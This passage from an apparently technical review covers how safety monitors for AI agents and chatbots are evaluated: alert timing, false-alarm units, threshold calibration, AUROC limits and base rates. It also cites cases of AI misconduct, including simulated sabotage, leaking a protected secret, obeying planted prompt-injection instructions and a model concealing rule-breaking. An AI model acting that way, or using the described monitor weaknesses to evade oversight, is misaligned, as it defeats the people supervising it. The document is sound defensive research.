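The "early-warning rate" is the share of detected failures in which the first alert came before the onset. Like EIR, it leaves out failures the monitor missed, so it has to be read alongside the detection rate. De Negri and colleagues compare it with the early-warning rate of alerts that fire on random tokens, at a frequency calibrated to the same 5% limit.

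They tested three open models, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on prompts about mathematics, code, instruction following and medicine. Between 3% and 9% of the responses in the main test ended in a loop. The monitors were linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations at one layer after each token. The table gives results for "frozen" probes, which leave the model itself unchanged:

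| Model | Loops detected | First alert before onset | Same, random alerts | Median first alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before onset |
| Llama | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before onset |
| Mistral | 99% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after onset |

The Mistral probe mostly detects loops that are already under way. A report that gave only detection rates would miss this and present the three probes as equally good. Among the loops each detected, the probe warned in advance of 26% and random alerts of 17%, but random alerts fired on only 35% of the loops. As a share of all loops, the figures are 26% and 6%. The probe has some ability to warn, though much less than its detection rate suggests. On prompts from two sources absent from its training data, its early-warning rate fell to 12%, and the Llama probe's fell to 20%.

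Response length alone gives near-perfect scores on the usual metrics, because every looping response in this test runs to the limit of 4,096 tokens and few healthy ones do. A rule that flags only the last token of a response that reaches the limit detects every loop and has an AUROC of at least 0.998 on all three models. But the model has already finished by then, so the alert always comes too late to interrupt the loop. The median alert comes about 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the loop begins.

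De Negri and colleagues also show how little AUROC depends on timing. They took a probe with an AUROC of 0.9998 on Apertus and made two artificial versions of its output. One version shuffled the token scores within each response. The other kept only the highest score in each response and set the rest to the minimum. AUROC for whole responses uses only each response's highest score, so it stayed at 0.9998 for both versions. With the false-alarm limit at 1%, the first alert came before the onset in 24% of detected loops for the original probe, 96% for the shuffled version, and 1% for the version that kept only the highest score. No live monitor could produce the shuffled scores, since shuffling moves scores from inside the loop to the start of the response.

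Choosing a monitor by AUROC can mean choosing one that gives less warning. Warning coverage is the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that a probe flags. Among 27 probes for Apertus, the ranking by AUROC on validation data agreed only weakly with the ranking by warning coverage on test data (rank correlation 0.33). Ranking the probes by warning coverage on validation data predicted the test ranking much better (0.94).

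Repetition loops are a test case here. They are not sabotage, and there is no reason to expect the model to hide them. This experiment doesn't address whether activations also change before a model starts to sabotage a task. Researchers could use the protocol on sabotage if they had labels for when it starts.

### Full recall just before the end

An agent's run can fail without anyone knowing which step caused it. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, train monitors to predict failure from the final outcome alone, on runs from four benchmarks of ordinary agent tasks. These are failures to complete a task, such as leaving a customer's phone problem unsolved. Huang and colleagues measure lead from the end of the run:

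lead = (T − A) ÷ T,

where T is the number of steps in the failed run and A is the step of the first alert. A missed failure counts as zero, and the published figure is the average over all failed runs.

One of their baselines learns the usual mix of actions in successful runs and flags runs that differ from it. On three of the four benchmarks, it caught every failed run before its last step and raised false alarms in only 7% to 10% of successful runs. It is an excellent monitor by the usual measures, even though its average lead was only 4% to 8% of the run, or one or two steps in a run of average length.

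The monitor that Huang and colleagues propose, when trained to predict failures within three steps, caught 96% of failures on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its average lead was 22% of the run, or about eight steps out of 37. On SkillsBench, the same version caught 74% of failures with a lead of 5.9%. The baseline did better on both measures, with a lead of 6.3%. A version trained to predict eventual failure had a lead of 56% on SkillsBench but caught only 70% of failures. A developer who wants earlier alerts may have to accept a lower detection rate.

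An alert can come long before the end of a run and still be late. If an agent makes its fatal mistake at step 5 of 40 and the monitor fires at step 20, the alert leads the end of the run by 50% of its length but comes 15 steps after the mistake. Measuring lead from the end of the run is reasonable when nobody has labelled where the failure began, but a developer shouldn't present it as time before the harm.

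### How streaming guardrails score early alerts

Streaming guardrails check a chatbot's reply while the model is still writing it. Their developers also measure timing, but from different starting points. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts from the start of the response. Its measure, Detection@k, is the share of unsafe responses flagged within the first k sentences. The guardrail flagged 90.5% within the first two sentences, averaged over five benchmarks, and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe responses.

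If a response first becomes unsafe at its fourth sentence, an alert at the first sentence counts as a hit for every k, but an alert at the fourth is a miss at k = 2. The measure therefore rewards alerts raised before the response contains anything unsafe. The user's request, which the guardrail also reads, may justify an early alert, but harmful requests often lead to harmless refusals.

A monitor's false alarm rate on safe responses helps to show whether its early alerts are a reaction to signs of unsafe text or whether it flags most responses early. On StreamSafe, the test set that Yu and colleagues built, an older guardrail called LlamaGuard3 flagged 75% of the unsafe responses within two sentences, but it also flagged 59% of the safe responses at some point. SentGuard flagged 90% of the unsafe responses within two sentences, and its overall average implies that it flagged only about 5%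 of the safe ones. SentGuard's early alerts are clearly selective, although Detection@k doesn't show how many of them came before the unsafe text.

Other evaluations start from the first unsafe sentence but disagree about how to score earlier alerts. De Negri and colleagues describe three conventions in their review of previous work. StreamGuard's developers count any alert up to the end of that sentence as timely, including alerts before it. The Qwen3Guard team credits only alerts inside the sentence and reports earlier ones separately. Itkin, who studies detectors of invented facts, counts an alert before the onset as a miss. Ant Group's Sing Team (2026) takes a position close to the last two in *SingProbe Technical Report* and argues that a streaming guardrail should stay silent on a harmless beginning and respond promptly once unsafe content appears.

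The monitor that raised alerts at steps 12 and 33 of the 50-step run shows how much depends on the convention. Treating each step like a token or a sentence where necessary, the rules score it as follows:

| Scoring rule | Measured from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any alert in the run | Nothing | Hit |
| Felicia and colleagues | Onset | Detected, but no credit for timing |
| De Negri and colleagues | Onset | Early warning, 18 steps ahead |
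| Huang and colleagues | End of run | Hit, with a lead of 76% |
| Yu and colleagues | Start of response | Hit for k = 12 or more |

The alert at step 33 falls inside StepShield's window but gets no credit, because only the first alert counts and the monitor had already raised one at step 12. This rule makes sense if the first alert stops the run. But if a reviewer looks at step 12, finds it harmless and lets the agent continue, the alert at step 33 is the one that matters, and the rule underrates the monitor.

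### Warning or false alarm

Felicia and colleagues reasonably give early alerts no credit. Their monitors check each action before it runs, so an alert at the onset is early enough to prevent the harm. An alert five steps earlier interrupts legitimate work without preventing any more harm. Similar reasoning applies to SentGuard, which withholds each sentence until it has checked it.

De Negri and colleagues have an equally good reason to reward early alerts. By the time a loop is visible, the model has already produced part of the failure, and stopping it leaves the user with a broken answer. Early alerts would also be useful against sabotage if the monitor runs alongside the agent and can't hold back its actions, or if the harmful step looks innocent on its own and only the preparation reveals the harm.

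The value of an early alert depends partly on how quickly the system can respond and partly on whether the alert is related to the coming event. Evaluators can measure the second by matching each rogue run with a clean run of the same task. They check whether the monitor fired before the rogue behavior began, and whether it fired by the same step in the clean run. If the early alerts are real warnings, they should be much more common in the rogue runs.

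Suppose a monitor fires before the onset in 40 of 100 rogue runs. If it fires by the same step in 38 of 100 matched clean runs, nearly all of those early alerts are false alarms. If it fires in only 8 of the clean runs, the share of rogue runs with an early warning, corrected for false alarms, is (0.40 − 0.08) ÷ (1 − 0.08) = 35%, so it would be a mistake to dismiss all the early alerts as false alarms.

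StepShield's published results allow a rough version of this test. About 7% of the judge's 103 detections came before the onset, which is roughly 7 of the 108 rogue runs. The judge also flagged 6 of the 108 clean runs. Its early alerts are about as common as its false alarms, so it seems right to give them no credit. The pattern matcher flagged 84 clean runs, which suggests that its early alerts should get no credit either. An exact comparison would require knowing the step at which each alert in the clean runs occurred.

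Even matched runs can differ before the onset. Felicia and colleagues had the model write the rogue run's opening steps afresh instead of copying them from the clean run. Because the model already had to commit a violation later, it may have left small hints in those steps. Copying the steps word for word would remove this problem but leave the monitor no basis for a warning, so the test could measure false alarms before the onset but not foresight. To measure foresight, evaluators need runs in which the agent itself decides to sabotage the task, along with clean runs of the same task.

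Response length also complicates the results, and it affects PREWARN more. Healthy responses from Apertus and Llama usually end before the point where looping responses start to loop, so a probe whose score simply rises with length would appear to give early warnings. De Negri and colleagues checked this for probes whose training also updates part of a copy of the model, which flag many more tokens before the onset. On Apertus, these probes flagged looping responses long before the onset more often than they flagged healthy responses at any of the first 2,048 positions, which suggests a real signal. On Llama, the flag rate for healthy responses reached the same level once the responses were long enough, so some of the apparent warnings may reflect length.

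### Where the event begins

Every measure of timing from the onset also depends on where the annotator puts the onset. De Negri and colleagues put it at the first token of the first pass through the loop, before any text has repeated, when a reader can't yet tell that there is a loop. If they had chosen the first repeated token instead, every alert would have come earlier relative to the onset by the length of the first pass. On Mistral, the median alert came 108 tokens after the onset. With a loop 150 tokens long, the later onset would put that alert 42 tokens before the onset, with no change to the probe.

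Mistakes in the labels have a similar effect. In PREWARN, a language model first marked the onsets, and human reviewers then checked every one in the test data. For Apertus, the reviewers kept 74% of the labeling model's onsets. In 10 of 139 responses, the labeling model had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late, so alerts raised after the loop had begun counted as warnings. Correcting the onsets lowered one Apertus probe's early-warning rate from 73% to 70% and its median lead from 258 tokens to 214.

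StepShield's rule is sensitive in the opposite direction. The judge usually fires at the exact step where the violation begins. If the annotators had put every onset one step later, most of the judge's timely detections would have become premature alerts, which earn no credit, and its EIR of 89% would have fallen sharply. If they had put every onset one step earlier, the same alerts would have been one step late but still inside the window. The annotators agreed well on the onset (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but they were labeling runs in which a prompt had specified the harmful step.

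For ordinary agent failures, the onset can be impossible to see at the time. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the "decisive error" as the earliest step at which a correction could still have led to success. The definition is clear, but applying it requires knowing what would have happened after a correction. The paper gives full credit only when the monitor names exactly that step, and also reports the average distance between the named step and the true one. The distance has no sign, so naming a step two steps too early counts the same as naming one two steps too late. Both measures use the step the monitor names, not the step at which it raises the alert. A monitor that raises an alert at step 20 and correctly names step 5 gets full credit, although the alert is 15 steps late.

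Even when a test requires the monitor to name the exact step, it still needs safe runs to measure false alarms. In the same tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the exact step in 54.0% of the failed runs but raised an alarm in 43.2% of the safe ones. The specialised 7-billion-parameter monitor that Zhang and colleagues trained had a similar step accuracy, 59.5%, but raised an alarm in only 2.4% of the safe runs.

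Annotators would often have several defensible choices for when a capable agent's sabotage began, as in the simulated run in which GPT-6 Astra read Slack messages with a token it had found. An evaluator can score the same alerts against each possible start time. The choice of start time matters little if the share of timely detections stays about the same, but if that share changes a lot, no single figure describes the monitor's timing.

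## Counting false alarms per step, per run or per task

A false-alarm rate, like a detection rate, depends on whether it is counted per step, per run or per task. A developer who counts hits per run and false alarms per step can make even a monitor that raises alarms at random look useful.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) reports results that can be counted both ways. Raghav gave an agent a secret, such as an access token, and told it never to share the secret. A second agent then pressed it for the secret for up to 20 rounds. With the model Qwen3-32B, the agent leaked the secret in 38 of 89 test runs. Two monitors scored each call to the model before the model wrote its output: a linear probe on the model's activations, and Jev, a commercial language model that read the conversation. The probe's threshold was the score that 5% of calls exceeded in separate runs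 where nobody asked for the secret. Raghav then set Jev's threshold so that it flagged no more calls than the probe in the 51 test runs without a leak.

| Monitor | Leaking calls flagged | Calls flagged in runs without a leak | Leaking runs flagged by the time of the leak | Runs without a leak flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 82% | 5.5% | 87% | 59% |
| Jev | 26% | 4.8% | 74% | 61% |
| Probe, strict threshold | 21% | 0.1% | 26% | 4% |

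Jev flagged 74% of leaking runs, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8% per call but 61% per run. A developer could truthfully report the 74% alongside the per-call false-alarm rate and leave out the per-run rate. Corrected for chance, Jev's detection rate is only 0.33. In 18 of the 28 leaking runs that Jev flagged, it flagged only earlier calls and missed the leak itself.

The probe is much better than Jev by either count, with a corrected score of 0.68 per run. Both corrected scores are somewhat too low, because the leaking runs averaged about 11 scored calls and the others about 28. But if an alert stopped the agent, the probe would interrupt 59% of the runs in which the agent kept the secret. With the strict threshold, it would interrupt 4% of them but catch only 10 of the 38 leaking runs.

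Raghav found a smaller gap with gpt-oss-20b, a model that writes out its reasoning first. In runs without a leak, a probe on that reasoning flagged 2.4% of calls but 26% of runs. False alarms might be more common in real use than in either test, because the probe also reacts to permitted sharing. When the operator allowed Qwen3-32B to share the secret, the probe flagged at least 97% of the calls in which the model shared it immediately after reading it.

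### From a rate per step to a rate per run

If a monitor checks a clean run n times and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one follows from the same formula as the chance hit rate. Gao gives the results for 5, 10 and 20 checks, and also gives bounds for checks that are not independent:

| Checks per run | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean runs with a false alarm, independent checks | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
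| Lowest possible | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Highest possible | 5% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

If each run has n checks and the false-alarm rate per check is p, the share of runs with at least one false alarm can be anywhere from p to min(1, np). For example, a 5% rate per check means 50 false alarms in 100 clean runs with ten checks each. If all 50 fall in the same five runs, 5% of runs have a false alarm, but if each falls in a different run, 50% do. Calculating the rate per run from the rate per check therefore requires knowing how the false alarms cluster, however many checks the test contains.

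Raghav's runs without a leak had a median of 23 scored calls. If each call had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 69% of runs of that length would have at least one. The observed share was 59%, which is lower because the false alarms clustered in some runs, but still more than ten times the rate per call.

A developer who wants false alarms in at most 5% of 20-step runs can divide that budget by the number of steps and allow 0.25% per step. This keeps the rate per run within 5% even if false alarms at different steps are dependent. But if alerts cluster, the threshold is stricter than necessary and reduces detections. Measuring the rate per run directly is better. A run raises an alert exactly when its highest score crosses the threshold, so the developer can record the highest score in each clean run and use those scores to set the threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*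 (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines false alarms this way, as the share of safe outputs that the monitor flags at any point. Huang and colleagues also count both hits and false alarms per run.

A rate per step can still be the right measure if a false alarm sets the agent back only one step. The full monitor in Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, 33% of sessions with 100 independent harmless actions would have at least one false alarm. Anthropic acknowledges that this would be a serious problem if each false alarm ended the session. Instead, the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way to do the task. The system calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic later reported that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included at least one block. That figure includes justified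 blocks, so it isn't a false-alarm rate, but it is a better guide than the 0.4% to how often a user should expect an interruption.

### Thresholds chosen on the test set

Choosing the right unit doesn't help if the developer picks the threshold on the same runs used for the published results. Suppose a test has 100 clean runs and the developer lowers the threshold until exactly five of them raise an alert. The report then gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the expected rate on new runs is 5.9%, and there is a 62% chance that the true rate is above 5%. The detection rate at this threshold is also too high, because a threshold set too low for clean runs catches more harmful runs too.

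In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each, with half the points clean on average. On each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true rate below 5%. Choosing thresholds by the average false-alarm rate over five parts of the data, a form of cross-validation, did no better.

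Setting a monitor's threshold on its training runs can also produce more false alarms than intended. Raghav used the test runs to choose the strict threshold in the table, to show the trade-off between detections and interruptions, and warns that a real system would need to set it on other data. A threshold set on the training runs, with the same aim of flagging about one run in twenty, flagged 29% of the test runs without a leak. This is probably because a trained probe separates its training examples better than new ones, so a threshold that looks strict on the training data flags too many new runs.

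A developer needs three sets of runs: one to train the monitor, one to set the threshold (the calibration set) and one to measure the results. A threshold is "locked" if the developer fixes it before looking at the test results. Prompts need the same separation. Anthropic tuned the fast filter in auto mode on the same 52 dangerous actions that supplied its published detection rate of 93.4%, so that rate may be too high. In a later test, the safety company Apollo Research gave Anthropic one set of attacks to learn from and withheld another. On the withheld set, the revised monitor caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic reports that the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure combines the withheld attacks with those Anthropic had already seen.

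### How many clean runs a threshold needs

A calibration set must also be large enough. Suppose a developer has n independent clean runs and wants the true false-alarm rate to be at most α. The most cautious threshold that the data can support is the highest score among the n runs, with an alert only for scores above it. The number of runs needed then follows in four steps:

1. Take the top share α of all possible clean runs, ranked by score. The threshold is too low only if none of the n runs comes from this top share.
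2. One run falls outside the top share with probability 1 − α.
3. All n runs fall outside it with probability (1 − α)^n.
4. For this probability to be at most δ, the accepted risk of a bad threshold, n must satisfy

n ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − α).

For a false-alarm rate of 5% with 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05, and n is at least 58.4, so the developer needs 59 clean runs. The number grows quickly for stricter limits:

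| False-alarm limit | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula follows from the method of Tong and colleagues, and *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) states it. It gives the minimum number of runs needed to set any threshold, but does not predict how many events that threshold will catch. With only 59 runs, the threshold has to be the highest clean score, so one unusual run can raise it and reduce the detection rate. Under the 5% limit, a developer needs 93 runs to use the second-highest score instead.

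These runs must be independent. Fifty-nine steps from one run don't qualify, and neither do 59 attempts at the same task, because the monitor may react to something they all share. The runs must also resemble those the monitor will check in use.

A weaker guarantee needs fewer runs. Schirmer and colleagues compare two methods. One keeps the false-alarm rate below the limit on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, and the other keeps it below the limit for all but a share δ of those sets. For a 5% limit, the average guarantee needs only 19 clean runs. The stronger guarantee leads to some missed detections, and Schirmer and colleagues recommend it when a violation would have serious consequences and enough data is available. *E-valuator* (2025) points out that the risk of a threshold exceeding the limit adds to the false-alarm rate the limit allows. If a threshold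 has a 5% risk of exceeding a 5% limit, the overall chance of a false alarm on a new run could be as high as 10%.

If there are too few clean runs, no threshold can meet the limit with the required confidence. In one of Gao's experiments, on a web-browsing agent, the test data contained 2,237 scored steps, but the calibration data contained only 23 independent clean task templates, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% limit. Gao's procedure therefore abstained by setting the threshold to infinity, so the monitor could never raise an alert.

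A monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms on any data, but reporting its false-alarm rate as 0% would be misleading because it would never detect anything either. In another of Gao's experiments, by contrast, a monitor with a working threshold raised no false alarms on 75 clean cases. That result is evidence of a low false-alarm rate, although the 95% confidence interval extends to 4.8%.

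Abstaining results from the guarantee Gao chose. Under the average guarantee, 23 templates would have been enough for a 5% threshold. But if the threshold is set at the highest of 23 clean scores, the true false-alarm rate has a 31% chance of exceeding 5%.

### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Gao's audit, published in October 2026, applies these rules to monitors that read a model's activations. It starts with an "Operational Validity Contract", which has eight fields for a developer to fill in before testing. The table shows them for the AgentDojo experiment, in which a planted instruction tries to hijack an agent:

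| Field | What it specifies | AgentDojo experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the monitor predicts | Whether the agent carries out the planted goal |
| Observability | What a monitor without activations could see at that moment | The conversation up to and including the planted instruction |
| Identity | What must not appear in more than one set of data | The user's task |
| Timing | When the monitor takes its score | At the agent's next step after reading the instruction |
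| Unit | What counts once | One case, attempted ten times |
| Comparator | The rival monitor | Text features, tool details and forecasts by a larger model |
| Calibration | The data and rule that set the threshold | Separate clean cases, 95% confidence |
| Cost | What alerts and monitoring cost | Only false alarms and hits, with no measure of review time or blocked work |

Changing any field changes the claim. For example, a result for single attempts is weak evidence about cases with ten attempts unless the developer can show that the two behave alike.

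The other settings were Models Under Pressure (messages that may involve high stakes), the LASR refusal data (requests that Llama-3.2-3B may refuse) and ST-WebAgentBench, the source of the browser tasks. In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that read only the text, one that read only activations and a joint monitor that combined them. The joint monitor gave these results, with each threshold locked on separate clean units:

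| Setting | Scoring unit | Clean calibration units | AUROC | Detection rate (false-alarm rate) at the 5% limit | Detection rate (false-alarm rate) at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | One message | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| LASR refusals | One request | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | One case, ten attempts | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
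| ST-WebAgentBench | One task template | 23 | 0.871 | Abstained | Abstained |

No monitor met Gao's requirement of at least 80% detection at both limits, although that requirement was specific to the project and the activations were still useful in the first two settings. On Models Under Pressure, the text monitor detected 37.8% at the 5% limit, compared with 64.2% for the joint monitor.

### Why a high AUROC allows a low detection rate

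AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. Rates up to 5% contribute only a twentieth of that average, so a monitor can do badly there and still have a high AUROC. Suppose its detection rate is D at a false-alarm rate of α. To the left of α, the detection rate can't be higher than D, and to the right it can't be higher than 1. The AUROC is therefore at most αD + (1 − α), which gives

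D ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) ÷ α.

With α = 5%, an AUROC of 0.957 guarantees a detection rate of only 14%, and an AUROC of 0.95 or less guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing 80% would take an AUROC of 0.99. Most monitors do better than this worst case, as the joint monitor did on Models Under Pressure, but you can't tell by how much from the AUROC alone.

Cautious thresholds explain some of the shortfall in Gao's table. With only 69 clean messages, Gao had to set the threshold at the highest clean score to meet the 5% limit with the required confidence. The joint monitor's 64.2% detection rate therefore corresponds to an actual false-alarm rate of 0.7% rather than 5%. With more clean messages, Gao could have set a lower threshold and probably detected more. The caution mattered less on the refusal data, where an ordinary 5% threshold without the confidence requirement raised the activation monitor's detection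 rate only from 71.9% to 74.8%.

Gao also found that AUROC and detection rate can move in opposite directions. Training a monitor on the refusal data specifically for false-alarm rates below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the 10% limit, its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This was an exploratory analysis on test results Gao had already seen. A similar attempt for the 5% limit reduced the detection rate from 71.9% to 57.4%.

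The AgentDojo monitor that averaged activations over the agent's whole input, which Gao had planned as a secondary analysis, detected none of 38 positive cases despite an AUROC of 0.922. The AUROC compares single attempts, whereas the detection count is of cases, each with up to ten attempts. The contrast therefore reflects both the weakness of AUROC and the change of unit, and it is unclear how much each contributed.

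### Ten attempts at the same task

In the AgentDojo experiment, Gao ran the agent ten times on each case with different random seeds. The agent might carry out the planted goal in some attempts and ignore it in others. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged at least one safe attempt, and as a hit if it flagged at least one unsafe attempt. Of the 82 test cases, 75 had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one unsafe attempt. The 31 cases with both kinds of attempt could count as both a false alarm and a hit.

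This unit suits a system that may retry a task, where each retry gives the monitor another chance to interrupt. It doesn't suit an agent that runs once or stops at the first alert. At the 5% limit, the text monitor detected 5% of positive cases with ten attempts, but 36% when Gao used only the first attempt and recalculated the threshold. When Gao tested each of the ten attempts separately at the 10% limit, the text monitor's detection rate ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on the random seed. Some of that range is noise, since the first attempt, for example, had only 14 positive cases.

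### When a locked threshold doesn't carry over

With thresholds set for the 10% limit on AgentDojo, the activation monitor raised false alarms in 18.7% of clean cases, and the text and joint monitors did so in 20.0%. The 100 clean calibration cases were enough to set a threshold for this limit, since Gao could use the fifth-highest score and be 95% confident that the true rate was below 8.9%. If the test cases had come from the same distribution, the activation monitor would have had a 0.17% chance of 14 or more false alarms in 75 cases, so the test cases must have differed in a way that raised the scores. They involved different user tasks, and at the 5% limit, every correct detection and both of the text monitor's false alarms came from Slack tasks.

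Other locked thresholds have stayed closer to their targets. Huang and colleagues set theirs to limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs, using runs from the same four benchmarks that were kept separate from the test runs. The average rate on the test runs was between 7% and 13% in all 24 combinations of benchmark and warning horizon. The method guarantees the limit only on average, so some rates above 10% are expected, but on one benchmark every version of the monitor exceeded 10%.

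The audit doesn't show that activation monitors generally fail. Its two agent experiments used a single layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo involved one type of attack. In the other two settings, results on the same benchmarks were already known. In the refusal data, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. Removing them lowered the joint monitor's detection rate at the 5% limit slightly, from 71.9% to 70.7%. Gao didn't test attackers who adapt to the monitor.

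Gao also didn't measure how much harm false alarms do, so the 5% and 10% limits are conventions. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robot monitors, calculates the false-alarm rate at which interventions stop being worthwhile. One monitor detected 87.9% of failures with a threshold intended for 5% false alarms, but its actual rate on new runs was 7.25%. Given the harm from interrupting the robot, the break-even rate was 1.01%, so the monitor would have done more harm than good even at the intended 5%.

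## What a detection rate means when the event is rare

The share of a monitor's alerts that are correct depends on prevalence, the share of all runs in which the event occurs. If a monitor raises false alarms in 5% of clean runs, almost all of its alerts can be correct in a test where the event is common, even though almost all of them will be false when the same monitor is used where the event is rare enough.

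Let π be the prevalence, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, all counted per run. Among N runs, πN contain the event, and the monitor flags πDN of them. The other (1 − π)N runs are clean, and the monitor flags (1 − π)FN of those. Precision is therefore

Precision = πD ÷ (πD + (1 − π)F).

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alert given an event into the probability of an event given an alert. For a monitor with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a million runs would produce these alerts:

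| Prevalence | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 8% | 76,000 | 46,000 | 62% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |

The second row is close to one of StepShield's test sets, in which 8.1% of the runs are rogue.

The same rule is simpler in odds. D ÷ F is 19 for this monitor, so an alert multiplies the odds of an event by 19. At a prevalence of 50%, the odds go from 1:1 to 19:1. At 0.1%, they go from 1:999 to 19:999, or about 1:53. The alert is equally strong evidence in both cases, but in the second the event was very unlikely before the alert.

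### How low the false-alarm rate must be

Solving the formula for F shows what a rare event demands. At least half the alerts are correct only if

F ≤ πD ÷ (1 − π).

If 0.1% of cases are real events and a monitor detects 95% of them, at least half of its alerts will be correct only if its false positive rate is no higher than about 0.095%. That is about a fiftieth of the 5% that many developers aim for. For nine alerts in ten to be correct, the false positive rate can be no higher than about 0.011%.

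Showing that a monitor meets such a limit takes about as many clean runs as setting its threshold. To support a false-alarm rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 3,000 independent clean runs with no alerts, or about 4,700 with one alert. A test with 100 clean runs and no alerts shows only that the rate is probably below 3%. At a rate of 3% and a prevalence of 0.1%, about 97% of the alerts would be false.

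Evaluators can use the alert rate on ordinary traffic as an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, without labeling thousands of runs by hand. When events are rare, nearly all ordinary runs are clean, so the alert rate is only slightly higher than the false-alarm rate. OpenAI's misalignment monitor gave a grade of 3 or higher on 0.063% of simulated coding tasks. That would be low enough for a prevalence of 0.1%, if the monitor still caught most events at that threshold.

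Some of the behaviour that developers look for is much rarer. In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview sometimes broke instructions to get around technical obstacles. The company's monitoring found that the model was also dishonest about these actions, or made them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (single model outputs). At two cases per million completions, a monitor that catches 95% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of other completions would raise about 26,000 false alarms for every case it caught. The true prevalence could be higher, because the reported figure leaves out any cases the monitoring missed.

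### The base-rate fallacy

People who hear that a test is 99% accurate tend to assume that a positive result is 99% certain. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy because it ignores how common the condition is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the idea to programs that search computer logs for break-ins.

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations that writes 1,000,000 log records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the prevalence is 0.002%. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 to reach a precision of 66%, meaning that 66% of its alarms are real. Catching only 70% of intrusions would lower precision to 58%, while a tenfold increase in the false-alarm rate alone would lower it from 66% to 17%. Axelsson concluded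 that the false-alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits how useful such a system can be.

At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the site would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. One security officer might have time to check all 102, but Axelsson expected that after so many false alarms, nobody would care when the alarm went off. The evidence for this was weaker, because no one had run experiments on operators of intrusion detectors. Axelsson relied instead on studies of plant and process control, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

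The fallacy can also make the absence of an alert look like stronger evidence of safety than it is. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 99.995% of the runs that the 95% monitor leaves unflagged are clean, but the figure would be 99.9% even for a monitor that never raises an alert.

### Balanced test sets

Many evaluations use equal numbers of positive and negative examples. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether monitors can tell when a coding agent has made a decision its user ought to know about, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. Its benchmark has three parts. SpecGAP contains software whose written requirements leave out important behaviour, SilentSwap contains software that departs from its documentation but passes its tests, and FeedbackTrace contains real coding sessions, cut off before the user objected to something.

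In the main evaluation, every example contained something to report, and the prompt for FeedbackTrace told the monitor so. False alarms on clean examples were impossible. Sun and colleagues therefore added a second test with 50 positive and 50 negative examples for each part. They gave each monitor either the raw material or a graph that groups related evidence. The table shows four of the 18 results, with precision calculated from their two rates:

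| Monitor and test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 50% prevalence | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 with graph, SilentSwap | 76% | 12% | 86% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3 with graph, SpecGAP | 84% | 20% | 81% | 4.1% |
| GLM-5.3 with graph, FeedbackTrace | 54% | 16% | 77% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, raw input, FeedbackTrace | 90% | 88% | 51% | 1.0% |

GPT-5.6 Luna has the highest detection rate of the four but can barely tell the two kinds of session apart. Half its alerts on the balanced set are still correct, because half the examples in that set are positive.

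Sun and colleagues avoid the usual mistake by publishing detection and false-alarm rates side by side instead of precision or accuracy. Unlike precision, accuracy and F1, those two rates apply at any prevalence, as long as the examples resemble real cases. The monitor with 95% detection and 5% false alarms has an F1 of 0.95 on a balanced set and 0.04 at a prevalence of 0.1%. The 1% prevalence in the table is only an illustration, since decisions worth reporting may be common in long coding sessions. If they occurred in 20% of sessions, GLM-5.3's precision at its SilentSwap rates would be 61%.

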